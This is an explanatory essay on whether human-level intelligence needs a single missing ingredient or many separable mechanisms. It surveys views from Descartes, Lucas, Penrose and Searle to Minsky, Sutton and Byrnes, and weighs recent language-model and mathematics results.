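# Does human-level intelligence need one missing ingredient or many separate mechanisms?

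## What the question asks

Researchers disagree about what human-level intelligence consists of. On the single-ingredient view, one property, principle or capability accounts for it, and a machine without that ingredient will fall short whatever else it can do. On the many-mechanisms view, intelligence comes from many different processes working together, none of which is enough alone. The best-known advocate of the many-mechanisms view is Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, who thought people are resourceful because they can switch to another way of thinking when one fails.

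Suppose a woman comes home and her key will not turn. She tries it the other way, decides it may be the one for the office, and tries another. Then she walks round to the back door, finds that locked too, and phones her flatmate. A simple script for an electronic lock might send the unlock signal, open the door, and switch on the hall light. If the lock returns an error, the script stops. A programmer can add a line that resends the signal or tries the back door, but each such line covers a failure the programmer thought of beforehand.

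Someone who favours many mechanisms will see a separate one in each thing the woman did. She kept her goal while dropping her method, noticed that nothing was moving, remembered a second key, and realised that a flatmate could let her in. Someone who favours a single ingredient will reply that these are four descriptions of one ability, and that anything which really understood doors (or could really learn) would do all of it without a separate mechanism for each step. The example can't be used to settle the disagreement, partly because "intelligence" and "ingredient" are both still too vague.

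### General intelligence and mechanisms

General intelligence is the capacity to acquire and use skills across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. This definition draws on two well-known ones that differ somewhat.

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", based on what many experts' definitions have in common. An agent is anything that acts. In each cycle, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent sends back an action. Its goal is to collect reward. In the paper's toy example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess "one" every time, which wins half the rounds. If they are biased, a player can do better by keeping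 count of the results and changing the guess.

Legg and Hutter score an agent by adding up the total reward it can expect in every environment that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. In symbols, the score of an agent π is Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), where V is the expected total reward in environment μ and K is the length of the shortest program that describes μ. Nobody can calculate this sum exactly, but it gives a precise definition of breadth, which Legg and Hutter think the machines of their day lacked. If someone changed the rules of chess, for example, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would be useless until people reworked it.

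François Chollet, who devised the ARC puzzle tests, defines intelligence in terms of learning. His definition, as published by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, measures intelligence by "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". Efficiency is relative to what the system started with, how much experience it has had, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. These factors matter because developers can make a system do well at nearly any chosen task by giving it enough built-in knowledge or training data, and its score is then a poor guide to how it would do at other tasks.

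Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The answer depends on the definition, because the child learns quickly but the adult can do more. Their own measure gives some credit for fast learning, since a slow learner misses out on reward, but unlike Chollet's, it makes no deduction for knowledge that was there from the start. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), warns that definitions based on performance can be so loose that existing systems trivially pass, and that Chollet's can be so narrow that it measures a knack for one class of abstract puzzle.

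"Human-level" is also hard to define. People differ in ability, schooling and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks for comparing them with a machine, so *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) dismisses the phrase as a sociological comparison. That seems right about measurement, but the dispute over ingredients remains, because the woman at the door has something the script lacks wherever we draw the line for "human-level".

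Neither definition implies anything about how many things produce the breadth. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, separate two ideas that people often confuse: that a system is intelligent because it does well at many tasks, and that it does well at many tasks because it has an underlying property, intelligence. They imagine engineers designing robots for handball, badminton and polo. One engineer aims for good performance across all the games, while another looks for an underlying "athletic intelligence" and fails. The story shows that one can pursue breadth without believing in a hidden trait. It isn't evidence that hidden traits don't exist, since the second engineer fails only because the story stipulates that the games make incompatible demands.

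A mechanism is a process with an identifiable job that contributes to thinking, such as storing a memory or detecting an error. An older word is "faculty", and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science similarly describes faculties as functionally specialised parts that each produce a distinct kind of effect. Mechanisms are separable if one of them can break, disappear or improve while the others keep working. The standard examples come from brain injury. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists people who can no longer recognise faces or can no longer see motion, but whose thinking is otherwise normal. Two different jobs don't guarantee two separable mechanisms. For example, a candle flame gives both light and heat, and you can't put out one without the other. A separable mechanism also doesn't need its own area of the brain, since the same tissue can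 serve several functions.

### Three meanings of "one ingredient"

The strongest version of the single-ingredient view holds that the missing ingredient is something no program can have, whatever its size or training. Common candidates are consciousness and a kind of understanding that computation cannot produce. If this view is right, better engineering will not give programs human-level intelligence.

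A quite different claim is that the ingredient is a learning principle, a general rule by which a system improves from experience, such as reducing the error in its predictions. Machines could have this ingredient, and they may already have it and need only more data and computing power.

Another claim is that present machines lack one capability that people have and that engineers might one day supply. The preprint *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) gives three of the usual candidates: symbol grounding (a connection between words and the things they stand for), causal reasoning, and embodiment (having a body). Bakshi, who works at a law firm in New Delhi, thinks all such proposals are too simple.

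Someone could agree with Minsky that minds need many mechanisms and still believe that today's machines lack only one of them. Similarly, a car needs many parts to run, but it may fail to start because only its spark plugs are missing.

The learning principle is also compatible with many mechanisms, because it explains how a system came to be as it is, whereas the many-mechanisms view is about what the system contains. Natural selection is the clearest example. Organisms copy themselves with variations, and variants that reproduce more leave more copies. This rule contains nothing about eyes or kidneys, but it has produced animals with organs that do different jobs and fail separately, so a person with ruined kidneys may have excellent eyesight. It also produced minds, and *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes human cognition as "composed of many distinct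 abilities honed by evolution". Similarly, a rule that reduces prediction error might leave a network with many specialised parts because those parts reduce the error, but whether this happens in real networks is an empirical question.

People who believe in one learning principle and people who believe in many mechanisms may agree on what a finished mind looks like. They can still disagree about whether designers must build in the parts or whether the learning principle will find them in a reasonable time. Natural selection is an awkward precedent for both views. It produced intelligence without a designer, but it took billions of years, and most of the lineages it shaped never became very intelligent.

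### Necessary, sufficient, and a sample of one

An ingredient is necessary if nothing can be generally intelligent without it, and sufficient if having it is enough. Oxygen is necessary for a candle flame but not sufficient. People arguing about missing ingredients easily confuse necessary ingredients with sufficient ones. If thinking requires lasting memory and a certain machine has none, it follows that the machine doesn't think yet, but not that it would think with memory added.

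In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their 1975 Turing Award lecture, Newell and Simon proposed that a "physical symbol system" has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. Such a system is roughly a machine that stores symbols, combines them into structures and runs processes on those structures. By "necessary" they meant that any generally intelligent system will prove on analysis to be a symbol system, and by "sufficient" that any large enough symbol system "can be organized further to exhibit general intelligence".

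The claim depends heavily on the words "organized further". General-purpose computers are already very close to being symbol systems, so nearly all the work of making one intelligent lies in organising it. This is how Newell and Simon could say in the same lecture that there is no "intelligence principle", just as there is no "vital principle" that makes things alive. A claim of sufficiency can be true and still leave almost all the work to be done, so we should also ask of any learning principle what else must be in place before it is enough.

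Choosing how to combine scores for different abilities also means taking a position on whether each ability is necessary. Hendrycks and colleagues divide general intelligence into ten abilities worth ten points each. GPT-5, a 2025 model since superseded, earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, nothing for long-term memory storage, and 57 points overall. Adding the points lets a high score in mathematics make up for a zero in memory storage. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that in people an extreme deficiency in one domain typically impairs the whole. Multiplying the same ten scores and taking the tenth root would reduce GPT-5's total from 57 to zero, because any zero makes the product zero.

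Humans are the only known case of general intelligence at the human level, and a single case is a poor guide to what is necessary. Someone who had seen only a pendulum clock might say that a clock requires a pendulum. She might then settle on a broader requirement, such as a part that swings or vibrates at a steady rate. That would cover quartz watches, but it would still be wrong, because a sundial has no such part.

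Bakshi acknowledges this problem and offers a test. A property stays on the list only if its absence would prevent a system from acquiring and using competencies "across some non-trivial class of domains". It must also not follow from another entry, must belong to its own level of description, such as computation or law, and must have support from at least two independent lines of research. The test reduced thirty candidates to twenty-three, ranging from causal reasoning and curiosity to cultural transmission and participation in institutions.

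This is the right question, but the test is weaker than it sounds. Sight would pass it, because nobody can proofread a printed page or judge a painting without sight, and those tasks form a non-trivial class. Yet blind people are as generally intelligent as anyone. The test picks out properties whose loss rules out *some* skills, but a requirement for general intelligence should be a property whose loss leaves too few skills for the intelligence to count as general. The test can also be applied only by argument, since nobody can take the body away from a general intelligence to see what happens. Bakshi concedes much of this, writing that the case for necessity is stronger for symbol grounding and causal reasoning than for embodiment and social intelligence. Bakshi also calls the necessity of curiosity an unresolved question, but keeps curiosity on the list.

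Bakshi's main conclusion is that no single architectural advance can produce AGI, because the twenty-three properties do not reduce to one another. The natural selection example shows the gap in that argument, since one process produced both eyesight and digestion, which don't reduce to one another either. Irreducible properties are a reason to expect many mechanisms in the finished system, but one learning principle might still build them all. Bakshi does specify what would count against the conclusion: a single innovation that brings significant gains on at least three of the properties, across at least two levels of description.

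Other lists of requirements differ. The one in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) includes learning from limited data, acquiring new knowledge without destroying the old, and knowing what one does not know. The lists differ partly because some divide the same abilities more finely than others, so nobody can count the ingredients without first defining what counts as one. Separability is the most useful standard available because people can test it by disabling one mechanism and seeing whether the others still work.

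### Language models, agents and harnesses

Much of the current argument is about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A language model is a network with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Its training has two main stages.

The first stage is text prediction. Software cuts an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts all the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable, and repeats this over the whole body of text.

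The second stage uses reinforcement learning, in which the network produces whole answers and receives a reward for each, much as in Legg and Hutter's scheme. The reward may reflect human raters' preferences or the result of an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. The procedure then adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded answers more likely. The weights usually stay fixed after training, so a model in use does not keep learning as a person does.

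Engineers choose a language model's network layout and training rule, but they do not write separate parts for grammar and arithmetic. If a trained model contains such parts, they developed during training. Language models are therefore a fair test case for the idea that a simple rule can produce many mechanisms, although training on both prediction and reward might count as more than one rule.

A language model by itself only continues text. An agent, in the narrower sense now common in AI, is a language model run in a loop in which it acts, receives the result and acts again. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies tools and memory and controls the loop. Suppose the task is to copy a file. The model produces a command as text, the harness runs it, and the computer returns an error because the file doesn't exist. The error would end a simple script, but the harness adds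 it to the model's input, and the model produces another command, perhaps one that searches for the file under a different name.

This makes it hard to assign credit when an agent recovers from a failure. The harness may keep notes for the model, and Bakshi regards such memory as an external store attached to a model that does not change. The harness may also repeat failed commands automatically. If it repeats the unlock signal three times and the door opens, the recovery comes from the programmer's extra line. If the model reads the error and proposes the back door, which no line of the harness mentions, the case is much closer to that of the woman with the wrong key.

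## The view that thinking needs something no program has

### Descartes and the universal instrument

René Descartes gave an early version of this view in part V of his *Discourse on Method* (1637). He wrote that "reason is a universal instrument which can apply to every situation", while a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action. A clock tells the time because of how its wheels fit together, and making it grind flour as well would mean adding a mill. Descartes thought nobody could fit enough arrangements into one machine for it to cope with everything that happens in a life.

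Descartes allowed that a machine might beat us at some tasks, but he predicted that it would fail at others, and that these failures would show that it "did not act from knowledge". His argument combines a prediction about performance with a claim about understanding. Some later arguments make only one of the two, and only the prediction can be tested by watching what machines do.

In *The Emotion Machine*, Minsky (2005) replied that Descartes had only seen machines with one way to do each task. In 1936 Alan Turing described a machine that can read a description of any other machine and do whatever that machine does. Modern computers work this way, so one laptop can keep a diary and edit text without anyone rearranging its parts.

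That answers the point about parts, but it doesn't make the laptop resourceful. The door-unlocking script runs on a universal machine but still stops at the first error. Minsky also argues that a person who gets stuck has alternatives. We can judge how far away a cup is by its apparent size, by what overlaps it, by the difference between the views from our two eyes, or by remembering where we put it. Each method often fails, but we can switch to another, so we rarely fall down the stairs. Programmers can write programs that switch methods too, so Minsky didn't see this as an inherent limit of machines.

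A follower of Descartes could ask what does the switching between methods. If it takes reason to pick the right method in an unfamiliar situation, Minsky's account still needs Descartes's universal instrument to do the picking. Minsky suspected that we can switch quickly because memory links the matching features of different representations, but this explains the speed of switching better than it explains choosing well. Still, Descartes's argument for impossibility relied on a fact about the machines of his day that isn't true of machines now.

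### The argument from Gödel's theorem

A more recent argument uses a theorem about formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them. A system is consistent if it can't be used to derive both a statement and its negation. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent system that includes simple arithmetic, a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is unprovable in this system". If the system proved the sentence, it would also prove that the sentence is provable, which would contradict the sentence. So a consistent system can't prove the sentence, which means the sentence is true.

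Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, turned this into an argument about minds:

1. A machine has a definite number of types of operation and built-in assumptions, so whatever it can produce as true corresponds to the theorems of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent and includes arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true.
3. A human being can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true.
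4. So no machine can do everything that a mind can do.

An engineer could add the missing sentence as a new axiom, but the resulting machine would correspond to a different system with its own Gödel sentence. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent must first specify a machine, and Lucas then finds something it can't do.

The weak point in Lucas's argument is the claim that we can see the sentence to be true. Gödel's proof shows only that it is true *if* the system is consistent, and a machine can prove that conditional as well as we can. To conclude that the sentence is true, Lucas also needs to know that the system is consistent. When the system is supposed to be a model of his own mind, he needs to know that he himself is consistent. But Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. So if we are machines of this kind, we should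 expect not to be able to prove our own consistency.

Lucas replies that people contradict themselves only by mistake, and withdraw one of the statements when they notice. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, but sane people won't assert just anything. He adds that we must assume we are consistent to think at all. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, Jason Megill answers that we might be inconsistent even if we have to assume we aren't. That seems right. Lucas himself mentions that the common-sense notion of a set turned out to contain a contradiction, although it was deeply embedded in ordinary thinking.

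*Provability of Consistency* (2026) goes further and argues that ordinary arithmetic can verify its own consistency in a weaker sense than the one Gödel ruled out. If so, machines may not have the limitation Lucas describes, but the objection to Lucas doesn't depend on this.

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose tried to repair the argument in his 1994 book *Shadows of the Mind*, and Penrose (1996) defends the new version. Suppose that a system F captures every method of proof open to human mathematicians, and let F′ be F with the added assumption "I am F". A mathematician who trusts her methods must accept that, if she is F, then F and F′ are sound, meaning that whatever they prove is true. Assuming she is F, she can then conclude that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ can't prove that sentence, although she reached it using only her own methods and the assumption that she is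 F, so Penrose concludes that she isn't F.

Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, traces the contradiction to the mathematician's certainty that her own beliefs are consistent. A reasoner with this certainty contradicts herself when she considers the sentence "I do not believe this sentence". If she believed it, she would also believe that she believed it, and her beliefs would be inconsistent. She is certain that they are consistent, so she concludes that she doesn't believe the sentence. But that is what the sentence states, so she now believes it and has contradicted herself. The argument doesn't assume that she is a computer, so it would apply equally to an immaterial soul.

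Penrose replies that the trouble arises only if the reasoner may judge sentences of every kind. He restricts his argument to statements that a particular computation never stops, and the sentence about belief isn't one of those. He imagines an oracle that affirms all the true statements of this type and no false ones. Such an oracle could trust itself without contradiction. But Penrose stipulates that it isn't a computer, so the example gives us no reason to think that human mathematicians are like it.

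Real mathematicians make mistakes. Alfred Kempe published a flawed proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and no one refuted it until 1890. Penrose says that such errors are correctable and that his argument concerns what mathematicians can perceive in principle. But an argument about an ideal mathematician leaves open whether real ones, such as Kempe, are machines. Penrose finds it hard to see how merely computational beings could recognise a non-computational ideal and strive for it, but this difficulty doesn't prove that they couldn't. Gödel himself concluded in a 1951 lecture that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some arithmetical problems are absolutely unsolvable.

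This argument does predict that machines will fail at some task, so *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) puts it among the objections that concern a system's inputs and outputs. Lucas thinks machines may outdo us in nearly all respects, and he calls the question they can't answer "rather niggling, even trivial". The prediction would also be hard to test on a language model. The model could easily print its own Gödel sentence and call it true, but it can also print false sentences, so this would prove nothing unless we knew that its assertions were consistent.

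Penrose's prediction is much bolder. He expects that sensitive enough questioning will usually, in the end, expose a computer that lacks genuine understanding. His book includes an imaginary conversation with a robot mathematician, and in 1996 he wrote that he did not believe a computer-controlled robot could talk in such an easy, intelligent-sounding way. His prediction now seems likely to be wrong, given how well today's chatbots converse.

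### Searle's room

John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, made an argument that doesn't depend on machines failing at anything. One of his targets was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt, and storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, most people say no, although this isn't stated in the story, and the program could give the same sort of answer. Supporters said the program literally understood the story.

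In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to others, and they identify the symbols only by shape. He doesn't know that the symbols coming in are stories and questions, or that the ones he hands out are answers as good as a native speaker's. He does everything a computer running such a program would do, without understanding any Chinese.

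Searle's general argument starts from the premise that a program consists of rules for handling symbols by their form, or syntax. His second premise is that minds have contents, or semantics. To an English speaker, for example, "hamburger" means hamburgers. His third is that syntax is never enough for semantics. The Chinese room is meant to make this obvious, and SIUE's *Searle*, an outline of the argument from a university in Illinois, adds that the same symbols and rules allow any number of interpretations. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for having a mind.

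Searle accepts that machines can think, because he regards our brains as machines whose chemistry and structure cause understanding. He argues that anything else that understands must have equivalent causal powers. Another material might have them, and he compares asking whether one does to asking whether something other than chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. So a manufactured machine might have the missing ingredient, but installing the right program wouldn't be enough to provide it.

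The best objection is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the stacks of symbols, and the whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle replies that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

This doesn't settle it, because a person can contain a process without knowing what the process achieves. My immune system can recognise a virus that I have never heard of. Searle also argues that if we credit the memorised rules with understanding because they process information, we may have to credit stomachs with it too. But the memorised rules can be used to answer questions about a story, which a stomach can't do. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) agrees that the system's failure to understand doesn't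 follow from the man's, but says the argument still raises a good question about how a system can understand Chinese when the part that handles the symbols does not.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that the replies to Searle never define understanding, so he can always answer that whatever the system has is not real understanding. Searle thinks clear cases make a definition unnecessary, since he plainly understands English and his adding machine plainly understands nothing. These cases show that some things understand and others don't, but they don't show whether the Chinese room understands.

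Searle also doesn't identify the causal powers in question. When critics propose a program that simulates the firing of every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain, he imagines a man producing the same pattern by opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes, and says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. If he is right, the pattern isn't enough for understanding, but he doesn't say what else in the brain is needed.

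Searle predicts only that a program will lack understanding. He stipulates that the room's answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, so no test of those answers could confirm or refute him. This helps explain why fluent chatbots have not ended the dispute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still deeply divided over whether language models understand what they read and write.

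### Dreyfus on relevance, and Brooks's missing element

Hubert Dreyfus thought programs would visibly fail. His *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and later work start from everyday skill. A learner driver may follow a rule about when to change gear, but an experienced driver responds to the road directly and usually can't state a rule that would reproduce what she does. Dreyfus called this skilled coping.

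His next premise is that rules alone can't settle what is relevant. The woman with the wrong key is right to ignore the day of the week, unless it is the day her flatmate works late. A programmer could add a rule for when the day matters, but that rule will have exceptions, and the program will need another rule to recognise them. People avoid this regress because their bodies, needs and way of life already make some things stand out as important. Dreyfus assumed that a program can use only explicit facts and rules, and concluded that it would break down outside narrow, well-defined tasks.

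The obvious objection is that nobody has to write the rules. A neural network runs on rules for multiplying and adding numbers, but none of them is about doors or flatmates, and its skill comes from training. Dreyfus took networks seriously when they revived in the 1980s, but replied that a network would generalise from its experience as we do only if it shared enough of our needs, bodies and brain structure. This reply retreats from the claim that programs can't have a sense of relevance to the claim that they won't have ours unless they are a good deal like us.

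His prediction was about what programs could do, so evidence can count against it. It fit the hand-written programs of the 1970s, which could discuss a restaurant or a table of toy blocks and little else. Language models fit it less well, because they usually pick out what matters in an ordinary request without a programmer having listed it for them. But a model that can explain how to carry a tray through a crowded room might still lack the physical skill to steer a robot through it.

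The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a more cautious suggestion in *The relationship between matter and life* (*Nature*, 2001). He noticed that robots and computer simulations of living things never seemed as lively as the real ones, and offered several possible explanations. Researchers might have set some of the numbers in their models wrongly, the models might be too simple, or they might need more computing power. Or all the models might lack something that nobody had yet thought of. Similarly, if someone who didn't know about mass simulated falling and colliding objects, the simulation would go wrong however fast the computer was, until somebody added mass.

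Brooks starts from the poor performance of models, and most of his explanations for it are ordinary. The missing element might also be something a program can include, as programs now include mass. A hypothesis this open is hard to refute, because anyone can blame an unknown ingredient whenever a model performs poorly. It becomes more plausible only if models keep performing poorly after engineers have dealt with the ordinary causes.

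### What the mathematics of 2026 tests

Mathematics is a good test of these predictions, because Lucas and Penrose took their evidence from it and because mistakes are relatively easy to identify. FrontierMath is the research organisation Epoch AI's collection of very difficult problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when the tier appeared in July 2025. Epoch released a corrected set of 43 problems in June 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on that set and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated.

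The scores count most heavily against Penrose, who thought that mathematical understanding was beyond computation and that a machine without it would eventually reveal the lack. Because he said "eventually", no single examination can refute him, but he had most reason to expect the lack to show in research-level mathematics. The scores count less against Dreyfus. Finding the few known results that bear on a hard problem takes a sense of relevance, but the problem comes with its terms defined and its goal fixed, which is rarely true of everyday problems at home. The scores also have little bearing on Brooks's puzzle about what makes living things lively.

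These results don't affect Lucas's argument. He had already granted that machines might surpass us almost everywhere, and the FrontierMath problems don't require a model to establish its own consistency. Neither do the 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 with *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many of them include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step against fixed rules. A statement whose proof passes this check is a theorem of a formal system, and Gödel never showed that machines can't prove such theorems. Searle could also accept all these results, because his thought experiment assumes from the start that the room's answers are perfect.

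## The view that one learning principle is enough

Some researchers think a fairly short program could be enough for human-level intelligence, provided it learns. On their view, the brain has one powerful method of learning, which people have used to acquire abilities as different as playing chess and getting past a locked door. They think a machine with the same method could acquire these abilities too, without anyone designing a mechanism for each.

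Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, offers one of the most detailed current defences of this view. He thinks that human intelligence has a fairly simple core, that language models lack it, and that somebody will eventually find it. He hopes this won't happen soon, because he expects the result to be extremely dangerous.

### The case from the brain

The cortex is the folded sheet of tissue that covers most of the brain. People use it to see, speak and plan, yet it looks much the same throughout. According to *A ubiquitous spectrolaminar motif of local field potential power* (2024), almost all areas have the same six layers, with fairly minor variations. This similarity led neuroscientists to hypothesize that the whole cortex repeats one basic circuit.

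Haueis (2016), in *The life of the cortical column*, describes how Vernon Mountcastle came to a similar idea in the 1950s. Mountcastle recorded from single nerve cells in the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch. When he lowered an electrode straight down through the layers, most of the cells responded to the same kind of stimulation, such as pressure on the skin or the turning of a joint, at nearly the same place on the body. When he inserted the electrode at 45 degrees, the place on the body gradually shifted. He concluded that the cells form vertical columns at most half a millimetre wide. His co-workers were so sceptical that they asked him to leave their names off the paper.

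Mountcastle later made the larger claim that every part of the cortex performs the same basic operation. On this view, an area handles vision rather than touch because of where its inputs come from. Experiments on ferrets support this. Mriganka Sur and his colleagues rerouted nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the pathway that normally carries sound. Cells in the auditory cortex came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, though their arrangement was less orderly.

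Byrnes goes further in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, last revised in January 2026. He proposes that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, which together make up about nine-tenths of the brain, send out useless signals at first and become useful only by learning. The learning rules and the large-scale wiring can still be innate, so the proposal doesn't imply that a newborn's brain is a blank slate. Byrnes can't see how similar tissue could handle speech in one place and vision in another unless each area learned its function. A single artificial network design can learn very different tasks, since engineers train Transformers, the networks behind most language models, to produce text, music or commands for a robot.

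Some of his evidence concerns granule cells, tiny nerve cells that number about 50 billion in the adult cerebellum alone. They seem to mix incoming signals in a huge number of combinations, and Byrnes thinks each cell's mixture is largely random. In fruit flies, at least, the wiring of the corresponding cells differs even between genetically identical animals. If the mixing is random, genes can't specify in advance what each mixture will mean, so the cells that receive it have to learn what it means.

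The size of the genome also limits how much can be innate. Human DNA has about three billion letters, and each carries two bits because there are four kinds. That makes about 750 megabytes for the whole body. The brain has very roughly 100 trillion connections, and storing a single bit about each would take more than 15,000 times as much space, so the genome can't specify each connection individually. Evolution also had little time to add new faculties after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, some six or seven million years ago.

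People with essentially the same brain design as their hunter-gatherer ancestors learned to farm, do science and build rockets. Byrnes doubts that a brain made of many special-purpose parts could have invented quantum mechanics, which resembles nothing in our ancestors' environment. He can more easily imagine a learner inventing it by relying on very general patterns, such as the fact that things are often made of other things.

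### Do machines already have the principle?

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known argument for general methods in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He describes how researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision built their own knowledge of the problem into their systems. This helped at first, but in each field these systems eventually lost to general methods that improved with more computing power. Sutton names two such methods, search and learning. He thinks the contents of minds are too complex for us to write down, so we should build in only methods that can discover them.

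This is a lesson about what has worked best, which is a weaker claim than that one method is enough. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined search with learning.

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities serve one goal, collecting reward. For example, a squirrel that wants as much food as possible has to recognise nuts, climb trees and remember where it buried its store. Silver and colleagues suggest that a powerful enough agent that learns by trial and error might similarly develop perception, language and general intelligence, because they all help it collect reward.

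The words "powerful enough" matter here, as "organized further" did for Newell and Simon. A reward measures how well an agent has done but doesn't specify how to do better. Worms and squirrels both benefit from finding food, but only squirrels bury nuts and return for them in winter. Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, so the hypothesis could be true in principle and still be little help to an engineer.

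Developers of language models use both prediction and reward, and many expect the same methods to produce much more capable models with more data and computing power. Sutton disagrees, and has become a critic of language models because they learn mainly from text people wrote, not from the results of their own actions.

Byrnes has a similar complaint. He thinks language models get most of their ability by imitating the people whose text they predict, and that reinforcement learning adds comparatively little, because a long attempt at a problem may yield only one piece of feedback, right or wrong. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore but no new training data. Humans were in much the same position and invented science and a global economy, but Byrnes doesn't think the models would keep building new ideas on earlier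 new ones in that way.

Nobody can run this experiment, but Byrnes's view has consequences that are easier to test. He attributes the models' success at olympiad mathematics to the tens of thousands of similar problems in their training data. The FrontierMath results of September 2026 make that explanation less convincing, because research-level problems have fewer close precedents. But someone sets each of those problems in advance, and Byrnes doubts that the models can develop a new field over months or years.

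Byrnes also cites deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language and created one together. He takes this as evidence that human learning is not imitation. The psychologist Steven Pinker used the same children to argue that people have an instinct for language. Imitation is certainly a poor explanation for what the children did, but we can't tell from this example whether they used a general learning method or one specific to language.

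### How far the brain evidence goes

The column is now in doubt. Fifty years after Mountcastle's discovery, as Haueis recounts, the neuroscientists Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams reported "the disappointing realization that the column may have no function". Many researchers now prefer to speak of a canonical microcircuit, a pattern of connections that recurs across the cortex. *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* (2026) notes that this idea requires neither sharp boundaries, which anatomists failed to find around columns, nor similar responses from all the cells in a group.

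The evidence for a standard circuit is mixed. Beul and Hilgetag (2015) point out in *Towards a “canonical” agranular cortical microcircuit* that the usual diagram comes from the primary visual cortex, which has unusually dense and distinct layers. They think areas with such different structures are unlikely to have the same connections. Early counts across several areas and species found 80 to 120 nerve cells in a cylinder of cortex 0.03 millimetres wide, but about 270 in the primary visual cortex of primates. *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex* (2022) concludes that later work has not supported uniformity.

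On the other side, *Neural architectures in the light of comparative connectomics* (2021) finds that the many similarities between circuits in different areas strongly support the idea, though it also finds differences. Even *An Attempt at a Unified Theory of the Neocortical Microcircuit* (2020), which argues for a single circuit, covers only the sensory cortex, because there is evidence that the frontal cortex does different computations.

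Byrnes replies that one algorithm can have different settings in different places. He notes that the three-layered parts of the cortex shade gradually into the six-layered parts. You couldn't turn one computer program into an unrelated one by small steps and have something useful at every step, so he thinks the two kinds of cortex run variants of the same algorithm. But if any difference can count as a setting, nothing could refute uniformity. Byrnes also makes the more definite claim that a researcher who really understood one area would be well on the way to understanding all the others, though nobody understands any area that well yet.

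Another objection is that the cortex can't do much by itself, and Byrnes agrees. As Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains, he divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The steering subsystem is mainly the brainstem and the hypothalamus, which lie deep in the brain and work from birth. In mice, for example, a brainstem circuit that detects approaching birds connects directly to another circuit that makes the mouse run away. In Byrnes's theory, the steering subsystem also supplies the rewards, so without it the cortex would have nothing to aim for.

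Some critics conclude that language models may already have a rough equivalent of the cortex and be missing everything else. Byrnes thinks the steering subsystem explains what people want, and the cortex explains how they work out ways to get it. He may be right, but his theory then combines many innate mechanisms for wanting things with one principle for working things out, though the striatum and the cerebellum may use different learning rules. Curiosity might be one of the innate mechanisms, and a person without any wouldn't learn much physics. Byrnes points out that not every part of the brain is essential, since people born without a cerebellum can live independently and hold down a job.

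The genome argument also doesn't show that brains learn by a single rule, although it gives good reason to think that they learn most of what they know. A short description can produce a complicated machine, and the same 750 megabytes are enough to build systems as different as the heart, the eye and the immune system. The genome has room for rough plans of hundreds of mental mechanisms, with learning to fill in the details. Byrnes concedes that 50,000 quite different learning algorithms in different parts of the cortex would still count as learning from scratch, although he doesn't believe there are that many.

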